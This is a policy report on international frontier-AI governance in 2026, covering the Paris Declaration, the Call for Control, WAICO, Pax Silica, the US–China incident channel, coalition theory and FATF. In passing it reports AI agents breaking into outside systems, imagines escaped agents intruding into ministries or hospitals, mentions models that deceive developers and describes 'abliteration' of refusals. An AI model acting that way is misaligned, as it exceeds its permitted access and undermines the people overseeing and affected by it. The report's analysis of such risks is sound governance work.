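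The declaration's strictest-sounding sentence is a promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". "Competent national authorities" set or recognise these standards, so the promise has little content where an authority has set none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based in the United States, whose government did not sign. Authorities in the countries where these companies sell their products can also set standards, and in Europe this may be the more important route.

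The developers were much more careful about independent evaluation. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence later limits that support again, to what is appropriate and consistent with existing practices. This is clearly weaker than the mandatory testing in the Call. OpenAI and Anthropic already let outsiders test some of their models, so they could keep this promise without changing anything.

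Developers also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of editing an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They wanted to address this while keeping the benefits of open models, but did not say how. They agreed that their organisations' internal rules must require continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for new capabilities, red-teaming, and reporting lines that protect researchers. They were only "committed to working on" a governance structure with independent oversight.

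Governments were just as cautious about the law. They recognised that it should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, both to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. Those aims can conflict, since a low cap on damages would give companies certainty but protect victims less. The text leaves open the difficult question of who should pay.

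### Incident reporting

At the Security Council in September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face all asked for better information about AI incidents. Seven weeks later, all three companies signed a text on the subject that is weaker than their own proposals.

The section opens with a firm commitment to information sharing, reporting and early warning. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" to keep one failure from spreading to other systems. But when describing what they will do, they only recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely news of serious ones, including failures of control and early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this news among themselves and with each other. The signatories also see value in exploring whether a permanent mechanism would help and what it might cover.

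Nobody has explained publicly why this part is so weak. The companies may have wanted the signed text to include less than they had asked for in a speech. Governments may also have been reluctant to share news of attacks on their own systems. The signatories have put off acting on the most urgent practical lesson of the OpenAI incident.

The promise on whistleblowers is much easier to check. The nine governments committed to offering secure, confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. In a year, it will be clear whether each government has one. The channels will vary a good deal in value, because the people with the most to report work mainly in the United States, where a French or Canadian channel cannot protect them from being dismissed.

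### How the two declarations compare

| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission on the first list; 21 countries the next day | 9 countries and 9 companies on the Dutch list |
| Main content | Requests for mandatory testing, common standards and a possible international institution | Promises on evaluation, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and whistleblowing |
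| Deadlines | None | None |
| Enforcement | None | None beyond what national authorities can already do |
| Relation to the UN | Asks UN members to explore a new institution | Cites the Security Council meeting but gives the UN no task |

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both declarations from the start. The Paris signatories cite the Call as part of the groundwork for their own text, but the other 15 countries on the Call's first list, including Germany, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, did not sign that text, and neither did the European Commission. They may not have been invited, or they may have needed more time, since three governments appeared on the Paris list only after the first version was public.

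The Call's signatories want stronger commitments than the Paris text contains, including thresholds and verification, but they represent few of the companies that would have to comply. The Paris signatories include two of the most important companies. A stronger agreement would combine the Call's demands with the Paris list of developers, and add Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories.

Neither text names the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue. The Call refers to "existing international mechanisms", which presumably include both. The Paris signatories list the Security Council meeting next to the Hiroshima process, the Evian meeting, the Call and the safety commitments companies made in Seoul. They expect the Network to help with evaluation and leave accountability to national authorities. If UN members want to explore the institution proposed in the Call, their first good opportunity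 is the Dialogue's session in May 2027, when governments are due to agree on priorities.

### The charge that the Paris text lacks teeth

According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, said that the Paris text lacks teeth. Stanciuc also points out that the text has no shared risk limits. CeSIA's recruitment notice from before the meeting, *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, makes it fairly clear what CeSIA thinks is missing. It wants binding commitments instead of voluntary ones. Specifically, it wants workable risk thresholds, evaluation that does not depend on companies' goodwill, disclosure required by law, and enough international coordination that no company has to choose "between caution and survival".

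By these tests, the criticism is largely right. The declaration contains no thresholds, developers still decide what evaluation is appropriate, and the promise to disclose is not legally binding. The declaration partly succeeds at coordination, because OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the same terms. But Google and Meta did not, so a signatory that pauses a model for safety reasons can still fall behind them.

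The companies had promised more on risk limits two years earlier. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, each developer agreed to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below them. The Paris signatories refer to those commitments approvingly but do not repeat this promise.

CeSIA also helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel with Bengio, launched it at the General Assembly in September 2025. Neither of the autumn's declarations contains such limits, and with weeks to go, governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

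Scott (2026) raised a similar doubt in the Canadian technology press, writing in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments or how well they could work without the United States and China.

No signatory seems to have answered CeSIA directly. The best defence is the declaration's own text, in which the signatories agree on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". This suggests that they see their promises as preparation for law, and a legislator could now quote OpenAI and Anthropic in support of such a law. Safety organisations disagree about the declaration, since LawZero and SaferAI signed it. These two may have preferred a weak agreement with the companies to a strong one without them.

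### What has happened since

Norway has done the most visible work. Urke (2026), in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, reported in October that the government was preparing a new AI safety strategy, while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Denmark, Estonia, Iceland and Latvia signed the Call but not the Paris Declaration, so Norway could use that role to bring them closer to the Declaration.

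Three days after the Paris meeting, the British and Norwegian AI ministers signed a statement of intent in Oslo. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two countries will explore closer cooperation between the British AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway. The institutes would share best practices on testing and exchange what they know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Norway is outside the Network, so the cooperation could let it learn from one of the most experienced testing institutes.

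The British and Norwegian ministers also want to make countries' approaches to governing advanced AI more compatible. But much of the statement is about other things, such as computing infrastructure and military uses of AI. It creates no legal obligations and does not mention the Paris Declaration or the Call, so it is at best indirect evidence that either government is carrying them out.

Britain's larger plan is still to take international AI standards to the G20. After the Paris meeting, it repeated that it wanted to do so in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China, which signed neither declaration, are both G20 members, so Britain would be negotiating with them there.

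## Groups led by China and the United States

The United States and China signed neither of the autumn declarations, but each leads a group. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty body that China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Pax Silica is an American-led alliance to protect the supply chains behind AI. None of the ten governments listed as signatories of Pax Silica's latest declaration has joined WAICO. In September 2026 the two countries also agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. This channel has more to do with the safety of frontier AI than either group does.

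### From proposal to treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the initiative's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: states should respect each other's sovereignty over how they use AI, and AI should become a global public good under a UN framework.

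Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Amandeep Singh Gill of the UN and ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries took part, according to Fudan University. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported at the time.

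For almost a year no other country publicly announced that it would, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN's Global Dialogue closed in Geneva, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the representatives. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

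Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six sent ambassadors or, in Vietnam's case, a chargé d'affaires, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the number of founding members had reached 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). SESEC's list has the first 37, and groups them as follows:

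| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
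| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half of the world's land and people. That looks high, since their national populations add up to about two-fifths of the world total. More than 40 percent of those people live in China.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents WAICO as the first of its kind. The Global Partnership on AI is older but has no founding treaty, so the description is fair if it means the first such body founded by treaty. SESEC calls WAICO the developing countries' counterpart to the partnership.

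### Who stayed away, and who joined more than one group

No EU member state signed, and neither did the United States, Japan or India. An analysis by the Hungarian university Ludovika attributes the American absence to Washington's opposition to regulating AI, and the European absence to the EU's AI Act, whose approach it considers incompatible with WAICO's. The first explanation is weak because WAICO does not regulate anyone yet, and rivalry with China is a simpler explanation. The second is also weak, since the AI Act has not kept EU governments out of the G7 process or the Network.

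Serbia, a member of the Council of Europe, was among the first 29 signatories, and Georgia, another member, signed two weeks later. Ludovika's finding that the wider European circle around the Council of Europe is missing is therefore only partly true.

Several WAICO members also take part in groups that China has no role in. Kenya belongs to the Network of testing institutes. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September, two months after they signed the WAICO agreement. Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya and Malaysia belong to the Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima process. These governments want access to technology and a voice in how others govern it, and membership in several groups improves their chances of both. They were probably not choosing China over the United States when they joined WAICO.

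### How WAICO makes decisions

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. The agreement creates a Council of all the members, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a Chairperson at its annual plenary session, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement leaves the Chairperson's powers to later rules of procedure.

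The Council decides by consensus if it can. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 founding members ratify, at least 26 must attend, and 18 of them could pass a decision, slightly less than half of the membership. China has no veto under these rules. Its influence will come from its industry and from hosting the headquarters, and perhaps from being one of the first to ratify.

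The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified it on 6 November, and Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) carries the text of the decision. Russia's government then decided to accept the agreement and published its decision on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). After those two, one more ratification will bring the agreement into force.

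Magliveras sees a risk in such a low number. An organisation of three members would have a quorum of two, and he writes that a single vote could then carry a decision. This is true only if the other member abstains, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. But his broader worry is reasonable, because the first members to ratify could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before most signatories have a vote. Signatories that care about those rules therefore have good reason to ratify early.

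### Money, joining and leaving

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The union has ten contribution classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council may also consider a member's development level and ability to pay. Magliveras could not see why the drafters had picked this model. One possible reason is that it lets very small and very large economies pay very different amounts without a new negotiation over each country's share.

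WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and can earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's aims. This safeguard will matter if AI companies become donors, because WAICO plans to put its members in touch with suppliers of AI. The Council could adopt the UN's rule of making such donations public when it writes WAICO's financial regulations.

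Any state may apply to join. The agreement sets no criteria for membership, but the Council must approve each application. If the ordinary voting rule applies and all 38 founding members attend, 13 votes would be enough to reject an applicant. The eight countries that signed in late July did not face a vote because the Council did not exist yet. The Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

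### Access first, safety second

The agreement gives WAICO four purposes. Members are to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, cooperate in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and address the risks of AI together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" systems. Like the UN process, WAICO covers only civilian AI.

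WAICO's listed functions are to match members that need AI with those that can supply it, help countries train people and build institutions, support joint research and open-source software, and coordinate national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is also to promote global governance of AI and work with other international bodies. None of these functions is specifically about testing models, reporting incidents or deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The fourth purpose is broad enough to cover all three, but the members would have to agree to take them on.

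China's stated plans have moved further towards access. In 2025 Ma expected the organisation to start with guidelines. After ratification in November 2026, according to EconoTimes, China said it would focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Training courses and data centres offer governments more tangible benefits than ethics guidelines, which would have taken months to negotiate.

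The supply-demand platform could introduce buyers to suppliers. For example, a health ministry might announce that it needs software to read X-rays, and the platform would put it in touch with companies that make it. Many of those companies would be Chinese. Xinhua puts the number of AI enterprises in China above 6,200 and the value of the country's core AI industry in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion dollars). Most other members have little to offer as suppliers. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese standards by default. They may well do so without being asked, because a country that buys a system usually gets the technical choices built into it.

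Access also has some value for safety. A country without trained staff or computing power cannot test a model or challenge a company's claims about it. WAICO could help by training evaluators. But so far China has mostly talked about helping members use AI, which takes different skills from checking whether it is dangerous.

Open-source development is harder to judge. Members can run and adapt an open model without a foreign company's permission, and their researchers can study how it behaves. But the developer cannot recall a model once it is published, so an organisation that promotes open models to dozens of countries will eventually have to decide whether some are too capable to publish. Members may discuss that question under the founding agreement, but they do not have to.

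Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt binding principles for AI without another treaty. He asks how the UN could ignore those principles if it told the Scientific Panel to draft a legal instrument. The Panel is unlikely to draft one, because its reports must be non-prescriptive. WAICO also seems unlikely to adopt binding rules soon. Its task is to "align and coordinate" its members' policies, and members outvoted on a strict rule could leave a year later. Common technical standards are more plausible. If WAICO's members agreed on one safety test for the models they buy, Chinese developers would have a strong commercial reason to pass it.

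### WAICO and the United Nations

China's Foreign Ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, reports that WAICO operates outside the UN system. Both descriptions are accurate. Many regional organisations also respect the Charter without being UN agencies.

One clause of the agreement deals directly with the UN's AI work. It makes promoting "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework" one of WAICO's functions. China has also made support for the UN one of the organisation's three work priorities, alongside capacity building and the supply-demand platform. According to SESEC, this support means helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals, so the tie to the UN in these plans is mainly about development. "Convergence"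 could mean that WAICO follows what governments agree at the UN, or that its members first agree on a position and then take it there together.

At WAICO's launch, Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. His hosts could take this as support for WAICO, which any state may apply to join, but it is also an argument for the UN, where every member state already has a seat. His presence gave WAICO some standing but no legal link to the UN.

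### Pax Silica

Pax Silica began in 2025 as an alliance on semiconductor supply chains. Its name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the mineral that provides the silicon for chips. No country produces all the minerals, chip designs, manufacturing equipment, finished chips and data centre electricity that frontier AI needs, so a government that controls one of them can put pressure on all other governments. China did so in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths in response to American tariffs.

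On 15 November 2026 the United States and its partners signed a new text in San Francisco, the *San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity*. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), citing the State Department's release, names ten signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Financial Times counted nine, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Ten is the more reliable figure because Radar Digital names every country. The alliance may also have members that did not sign the declaration.

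The signatories agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security. They want to find more suppliers, depend less on any one of them, and protect strategic technology from illicit transfer and unauthorised access. They plan five working groups, which will deal with:

- policies to encourage innovation
- the adoption of AI in strategic sectors
- the security of production chains
- secure hubs for investment and supply
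- the resilience of technological infrastructure

The declaration also has shared definitions. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components, know-how and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. Critical infrastructure covers energy, transport, communications, logistics and the digital platforms that supply chains need. Without common definitions, a company in one country can sell what another is trying to protect. The declaration is non-binding and brings in no tariffs or trade bans. Any specific measure will depend on what the governments decide later.

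The Financial Times, as relayed by EconoTimes, describes Pax Silica as a pact to safeguard technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. Under that definition, a technology is dangerous if it reaches the wrong hands. But a model that deceives its own developers, or an agent that breaks out of a test, is dangerous even if nobody has stolen or exported anything. None of the pact's five working groups is assigned to test models, and the testing institutes have no stated role in them.

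The two kinds of protection partly overlap. If governments agreed on how to protect sensitive software, criminals could find it harder to steal a model's weights. Guarding weights is also part of the G7's code of conduct for developers. More resilient power and communications networks would also withstand AI-assisted attacks better. Both changes would improve safety, though the signatories would be pursuing them mainly to stay ahead of rivals.

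Six of the ten signatories (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) test models together in the Network, or have done so, so it makes sense for them to leave testing there. The other four (India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) have joined an American-led group on AI security, but membership gives them no part in testing how models behave.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

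On 26 September 2026, after Xi's three-day visit to Washington for a summit with President Donald Trump, both governments said they would set up a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents and discuss risks and benefits. They also said they would hold a dialogue on AI in November. The Associated Press report on the two statements, published by Fortune as *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), calls China's one-page text "light on details".

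The incidents with OpenAI's agents that summer show why a channel could help. If an American company's agent broke into the systems of a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and could easily mistake it for an attack by the American government. An early call from Washington might prevent retaliation, as might a call from Beijing if a Chinese company's agent broke into American government systems.

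Such a call can help only if the company first notices what its agent has done and tells its own government. An official then has to decide that the event is serious enough to report and know whom to call, and the person who answers has to believe the explanation. The September announcement did not define an AI incident, name the offices responsible, set a time limit for giving notice or require companies to report anything.

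The announcement also left it unclear whether the channel covers military AI. The governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, so they may have meant to handle military AI separately from the channel. That division could be awkward, because in the first hours after an intrusion neither side may know whether it is dealing with a military operation, a criminal or an uncontrolled AI agent.

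On the day the arrangement became public, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel* reported. That position rules out joint research on frontier models, and probably any exchange of detailed test results. A warning about an escaped agent requires much less disclosure, because one government can tell the other which systems are affected and how to block the intrusion without explaining how the model works.

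In his remarks, Trump used the American lead as a reason not to slow down. This weakens one argument that a supporter of the Pax Silica alliance could make, that a secure American lead is good for safety because a country that is well ahead can slow down and test its models properly. That argument depends on the leading country intending to use its lead that way.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". He was speaking about the whole summit, which also dealt with trade and military contacts. The AI channel fits his description only if officials keep it running when relations are bad, and the two governments had announced just one round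 of talks. It is unclear whether that round took place in November as planned, or whether the two sides have agreed on what counts as an incident.

### Three arrangements compared

| | WAICO | Pax Silica | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 38 founding members by November 2026 | 10 signatories of the November 2026 declaration | 2 |
| Legal form | Treaty | Non-binding declaration | Political agreement |
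| Who can join | Any state, if the Council approves | Partners of the United States | Nobody else |
| Main subject | Access to AI and development | Security of technology and supply | AI incidents, risks and benefits |
| Part in frontier safety | Possible common standards | Protection against theft and disruption | Warnings after an incident |
| Still to settle | Entry into force, rules and budget | Specific measures | Definitions, contacts and procedures |

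WAICO has the firmest legal basis of the three, but its agreement leaves most of the substance to later decisions. The US–China channel has hardly any legal basis, but it is the only one of the three in which the governments that host most of the leading developers deal with each other. Their envoys had disagreed about international oversight of AI at the Security Council that same week, so even a narrow agreement to warn each other was an advance.

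According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute draws a sharper contrast between a Chinese-led approach, which it considers multilateral, open-source and inclusive, and an American one of export controls, exclusive groups and technology blocs. The institute is right that the Chinese-led group is more open to new members. Any state can apply to WAICO, while a group that exists to protect technology from China is very unlikely to admit it. But a large membership does not stop one country from leading, and China proposed WAICO, hosts it and was the first to ratify its treaty. Pax Silica includes India and two Gulf states as well as long-standing US allies, and its San Francisco declaration contains no export controls.

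Open membership is also more useful for some tasks than for others. Training courses and standards improve as more countries take part, while details of a stolen model or an unpatched vulnerability become riskier to share with each new member. An incident channel can start with few members, but it needs the right ones, and a warning between Washington and Beijing does not automatically reach anyone else. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital network in Kenya or Indonesia, neither country could use the new channel to find out what had happened. Both belong to WAICO, which could set up a warning system for its members, but that system would not include the United States, where the agent came from.

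## What theory and earlier small groups suggest

Long before frontier AI, governments formed small groups to deal with problems such as money laundering and the spread of nuclear weapons. Economists have worked out when such a group can hold together. They start from the fact that nobody can force a sovereign state to join an agreement, so each state has to be better off as a member than outside the group.

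### Why agreements among many states are hard to sustain

The economist Scott Barrett calls an agreement that passes this test "self-enforcing". In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. He presents a simpler model, which needs only arithmetic, in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

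In one version, each state that complies with an agreement gives up an amount c, and every state, whether it complies or not, gains an amount b for each state that complies. The gain could be cleaner air, or a lower risk that a dangerous AI model escapes human control. If k states comply, each of them ends up with kb − c, and every other state gets kb.

Suppose there are 100 identical states. A state that complies gives up c = 1, and every state, including the one that complies, gains b = 0.3. A state has no reason to comply alone, because it would give up 1 and gain only 0.3, even though its compliance would bring the 100 states a total benefit of 30.

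| States that comply | Gain to each of them | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 29 | – |

The stable group size is the smallest whole number k for which kb is at least c. Here it is four, because each member gives up 1 and gets back 0.9 in a group of three but 1.2 in a group of four. If one of the four left, the other three would each lose 0.1 by carrying on, so they would stop, and the one that left would get nothing instead of 0.2. No fifth state wants to join, because it gains 1.2 as an outsider and would gain only 0.5 as a member. The agreement therefore stays at four members, and the 100 states together get 4 percent of what full compliance would bring.

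In the model, a large group is stable only when each state's compliance does the others little good. Barrett writes that the world can sustain full cooperation "when a global agreement isn't really needed". If b is only 0.015, for example, the stable group grows to 67 states, but full compliance would be worth 0.5 to each state instead of 29.

The limit is still four members when states deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a cheat later. Their main punishment is to stop complying themselves, which also hurts them. Suppose one of four members cheats and then makes amends by complying alone for a period while the others punish it. The others get 0.3 each in that period, against 0.2 if they forgave the cheat and all four complied, so they have a reason to carry out the punishment. In a group of five, they would get 0.5 each by forgiving, against 0.3 by punishing, so they would forgive.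 Every member knows this, so the threat of punishment would not deter cheating.

Making the agreement legally binding would not enlarge the group either. In the example, members already keep their promises, and the group still stops at four because no law obliges a state to sign. Replacing the autumn declarations with a treaty would make it harder for the signatories to break their word, but it would give the United States and China no new reason to join.

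Barrett's model makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that states are identical and that everyone can see who complies. Even in an experiment designed to match its assumptions, players' behaviour gave very limited support to its predictions that more players cooperate when cooperation costs more and that the total number of players makes no difference. The exact group sizes it predicts therefore deserve little trust. The incentive to rely on others' efforts is much better established and appears throughout the history of climate treaties.

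### What a penalty changes

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed clubs whose members share something valuable and penalise states that stay out.

In the example, an outsider that joins gives up 1 and gets 0.3 back from its own compliance, a net loss of 0.7 however many members there are. A penalty of 0.7 or more is therefore enough to make it join. (At exactly 0.7 the state is indifferent, and Barrett assumes that it joins.) All 100 states comply, each gains 29, and none incurs the penalty.

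Starting a club is the hard part because members usually penalise an outsider through their own dealings with it, and a small club can impose little loss that way. To impose a total loss of 0.7 on every outsider, four members would each have to impose 0.175, whereas 70 members would each have to impose only 0.01.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a simulation with 15 regions, in which members put a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, and with the other rich countries already in, the United States was better off staying out by $8.2 billion a year. A 4 percent tariff made it better off joining by $44.1 billion. But at a carbon price of $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff, which suggests that a penalty large enough to bring states into a cheap agreement may be far too small for an expensive one.

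The Montreal Protocol, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has used a similar device in practice. Its members restrict trade with non-members, and nearly every country has joined. The trade rules are not the only reason. Barrett points out that a ban was worth so much to industrial countries that each would have wanted one even if no other country had acted.

Nordhaus chose tariffs partly because they can benefit the countries that impose them. Most sanctions hurt both sides, which makes threats to use them less believable. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may also lack credibility and legitimacy, though he gives one example of a threat that worked even against the United States. After the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs in 2003, the EU prepared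 tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the coming election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Trade rules entitled the EU to retaliate, but governments have no such rules for frontier AI.

### Why frontier AI does not fit the basic model

In Barrett's example, every state has the same compliance costs, but for frontier AI, most of the cost falls on the few states that host the leading developers. Iceland and Kenya have no frontier developers to restrain, so a promise by either country to hold back dangerous models would cost it almost nothing and make the world little safer.

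The example changes considerably if only two of the 100 states host developers and only their compliance counts. If both comply, each loses 1 by complying and gains 0.6 in benefits, a net loss of 0.4, so they refuse even as a pair. The other 98 states would have gained 0.6 each, or almost 59 in total, but they can't produce that gain by complying themselves. They can still penalise the hosts, and a penalty of 0.7 would again be enough. But the hosts would then be worse off than with no agreement, whereas every state came out ahead in the original example. The hosts would have good reason to fight the penalty, and the two most likely hosts are also the two most powerful states.

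The 98 could instead compensate the hosts with a total of 0.8, a tiny fraction of what they would gain. But they would then have to agree on who pays, which recreates the original problem among the 98. Countries such as Kenya or Moldova also seem unlikely to pay the United States to slow OpenAI down.

A group without the host states therefore cannot restrain development by its own compliance, but it can set standards. Standards are easier to agree on because a state that adopts one usually benefits directly. An institute that runs a test the same way as its partners can compare its results with theirs, and it gains more as others join. The Network's members needed no penalty to agree on testing methods, but their success is weak evidence about whether governments could agree to delay or withhold a model, because some of them would lose a great deal by doing so.

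Competition further increases a country's losses from restraint. When only some countries cut their emissions, Barrett writes, carbon-intensive industries tend to move to the others. In AI, customers and researchers could move from a cautious developer to a less cautious one, and a government that fears a military rival would also see this as a security loss. The United States would therefore lose more from restraint while China stays out, and the same would be true for China while the United States stays out.

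The two-host example gives more reason for hope. If b is at least 0.5, the hosts cover their costs by complying together, and neither can do better by leaving. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore not need dozens of other signatures to hold. But each would need to know what the other is doing, and a government cannot easily observe a training run inside a foreign company. The channel the two agreed on in September would carry warnings about incidents, which fall far short of proving compliance.

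The other reason for hope is that b depends on what governments expect. A host that thinks the benefits of restraint at home outweigh the drawbacks will act alone, as the industrial countries would have done to protect the ozone layer. The Scientific Panel's findings on loss of control, or another incident like the one at OpenAI, could change a government's view without any new agreement. Neither has done so in Washington so far.

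### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering, the practice of passing off criminal profits as legal income. FATF now also combats the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Its *Find out about the world, a region, or a country* lists 38 member countries and territories, including the United States, China, India and Brazil. South Africa is the only African member. Russia is still on the list, but FATF suspended its membership in February 2023.

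These members write the standards, and nine regional bodies apply them almost everywhere else. Each regional body evaluates whether its own members meet FATF's standards and how well their systems work, according to *Global Network*, published by the Caribbean body, CFATF. FATF's *Supporting the Global Network to strengthen the fight against illicit finance* (2025) reports that more than 200 jurisdictions now follow "a single set of standards".

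FATF (2026) describes the process in its account of a June meeting. After an evaluation, a country receives a list of key actions to complete within three years. If FATF finds strategic weaknesses, it can put the country under increased monitoring, commonly called the grey list. The country commits to a plan with deadlines and leaves the list after an on-site visit confirms that it has done the work. FATF puts the most serious cases on a black list and asks all countries to apply extra checks to them or, at worst, countermeasures.

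FATF updates the lists three times a year. In June 2026 it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia. In October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and left Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the black list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). It also warned Vietnam that it would consider further steps if progress did not improve by the next meeting, according to the *International cooperation* page of Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta.

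FATF cannot fine a country or close a bank, so its lists matter only because others act on them. Under British law, banks and other regulated firms must apply stricter checks to customers and transactions from black-listed countries, as HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains. The US Treasury tells American financial institutions to consider FATF's position when they review their own policies. FATF does not call for extra checks on grey-listed countries, but a bank may still decide that business with one is not worth the trouble.

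Together, these decisions by banks and investors reduce the flow of money into a grey-listed country. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that grey-listing reduces a country's banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of its quarterly GDP. The paper also finds a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published its decisions, which is hard to explain by weaknesses the country had all along. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, also finds a large fall in inflows. Both papers are good evidence that the lists hurt countries financially, but they don't measure whether the lists reduce money laundering.

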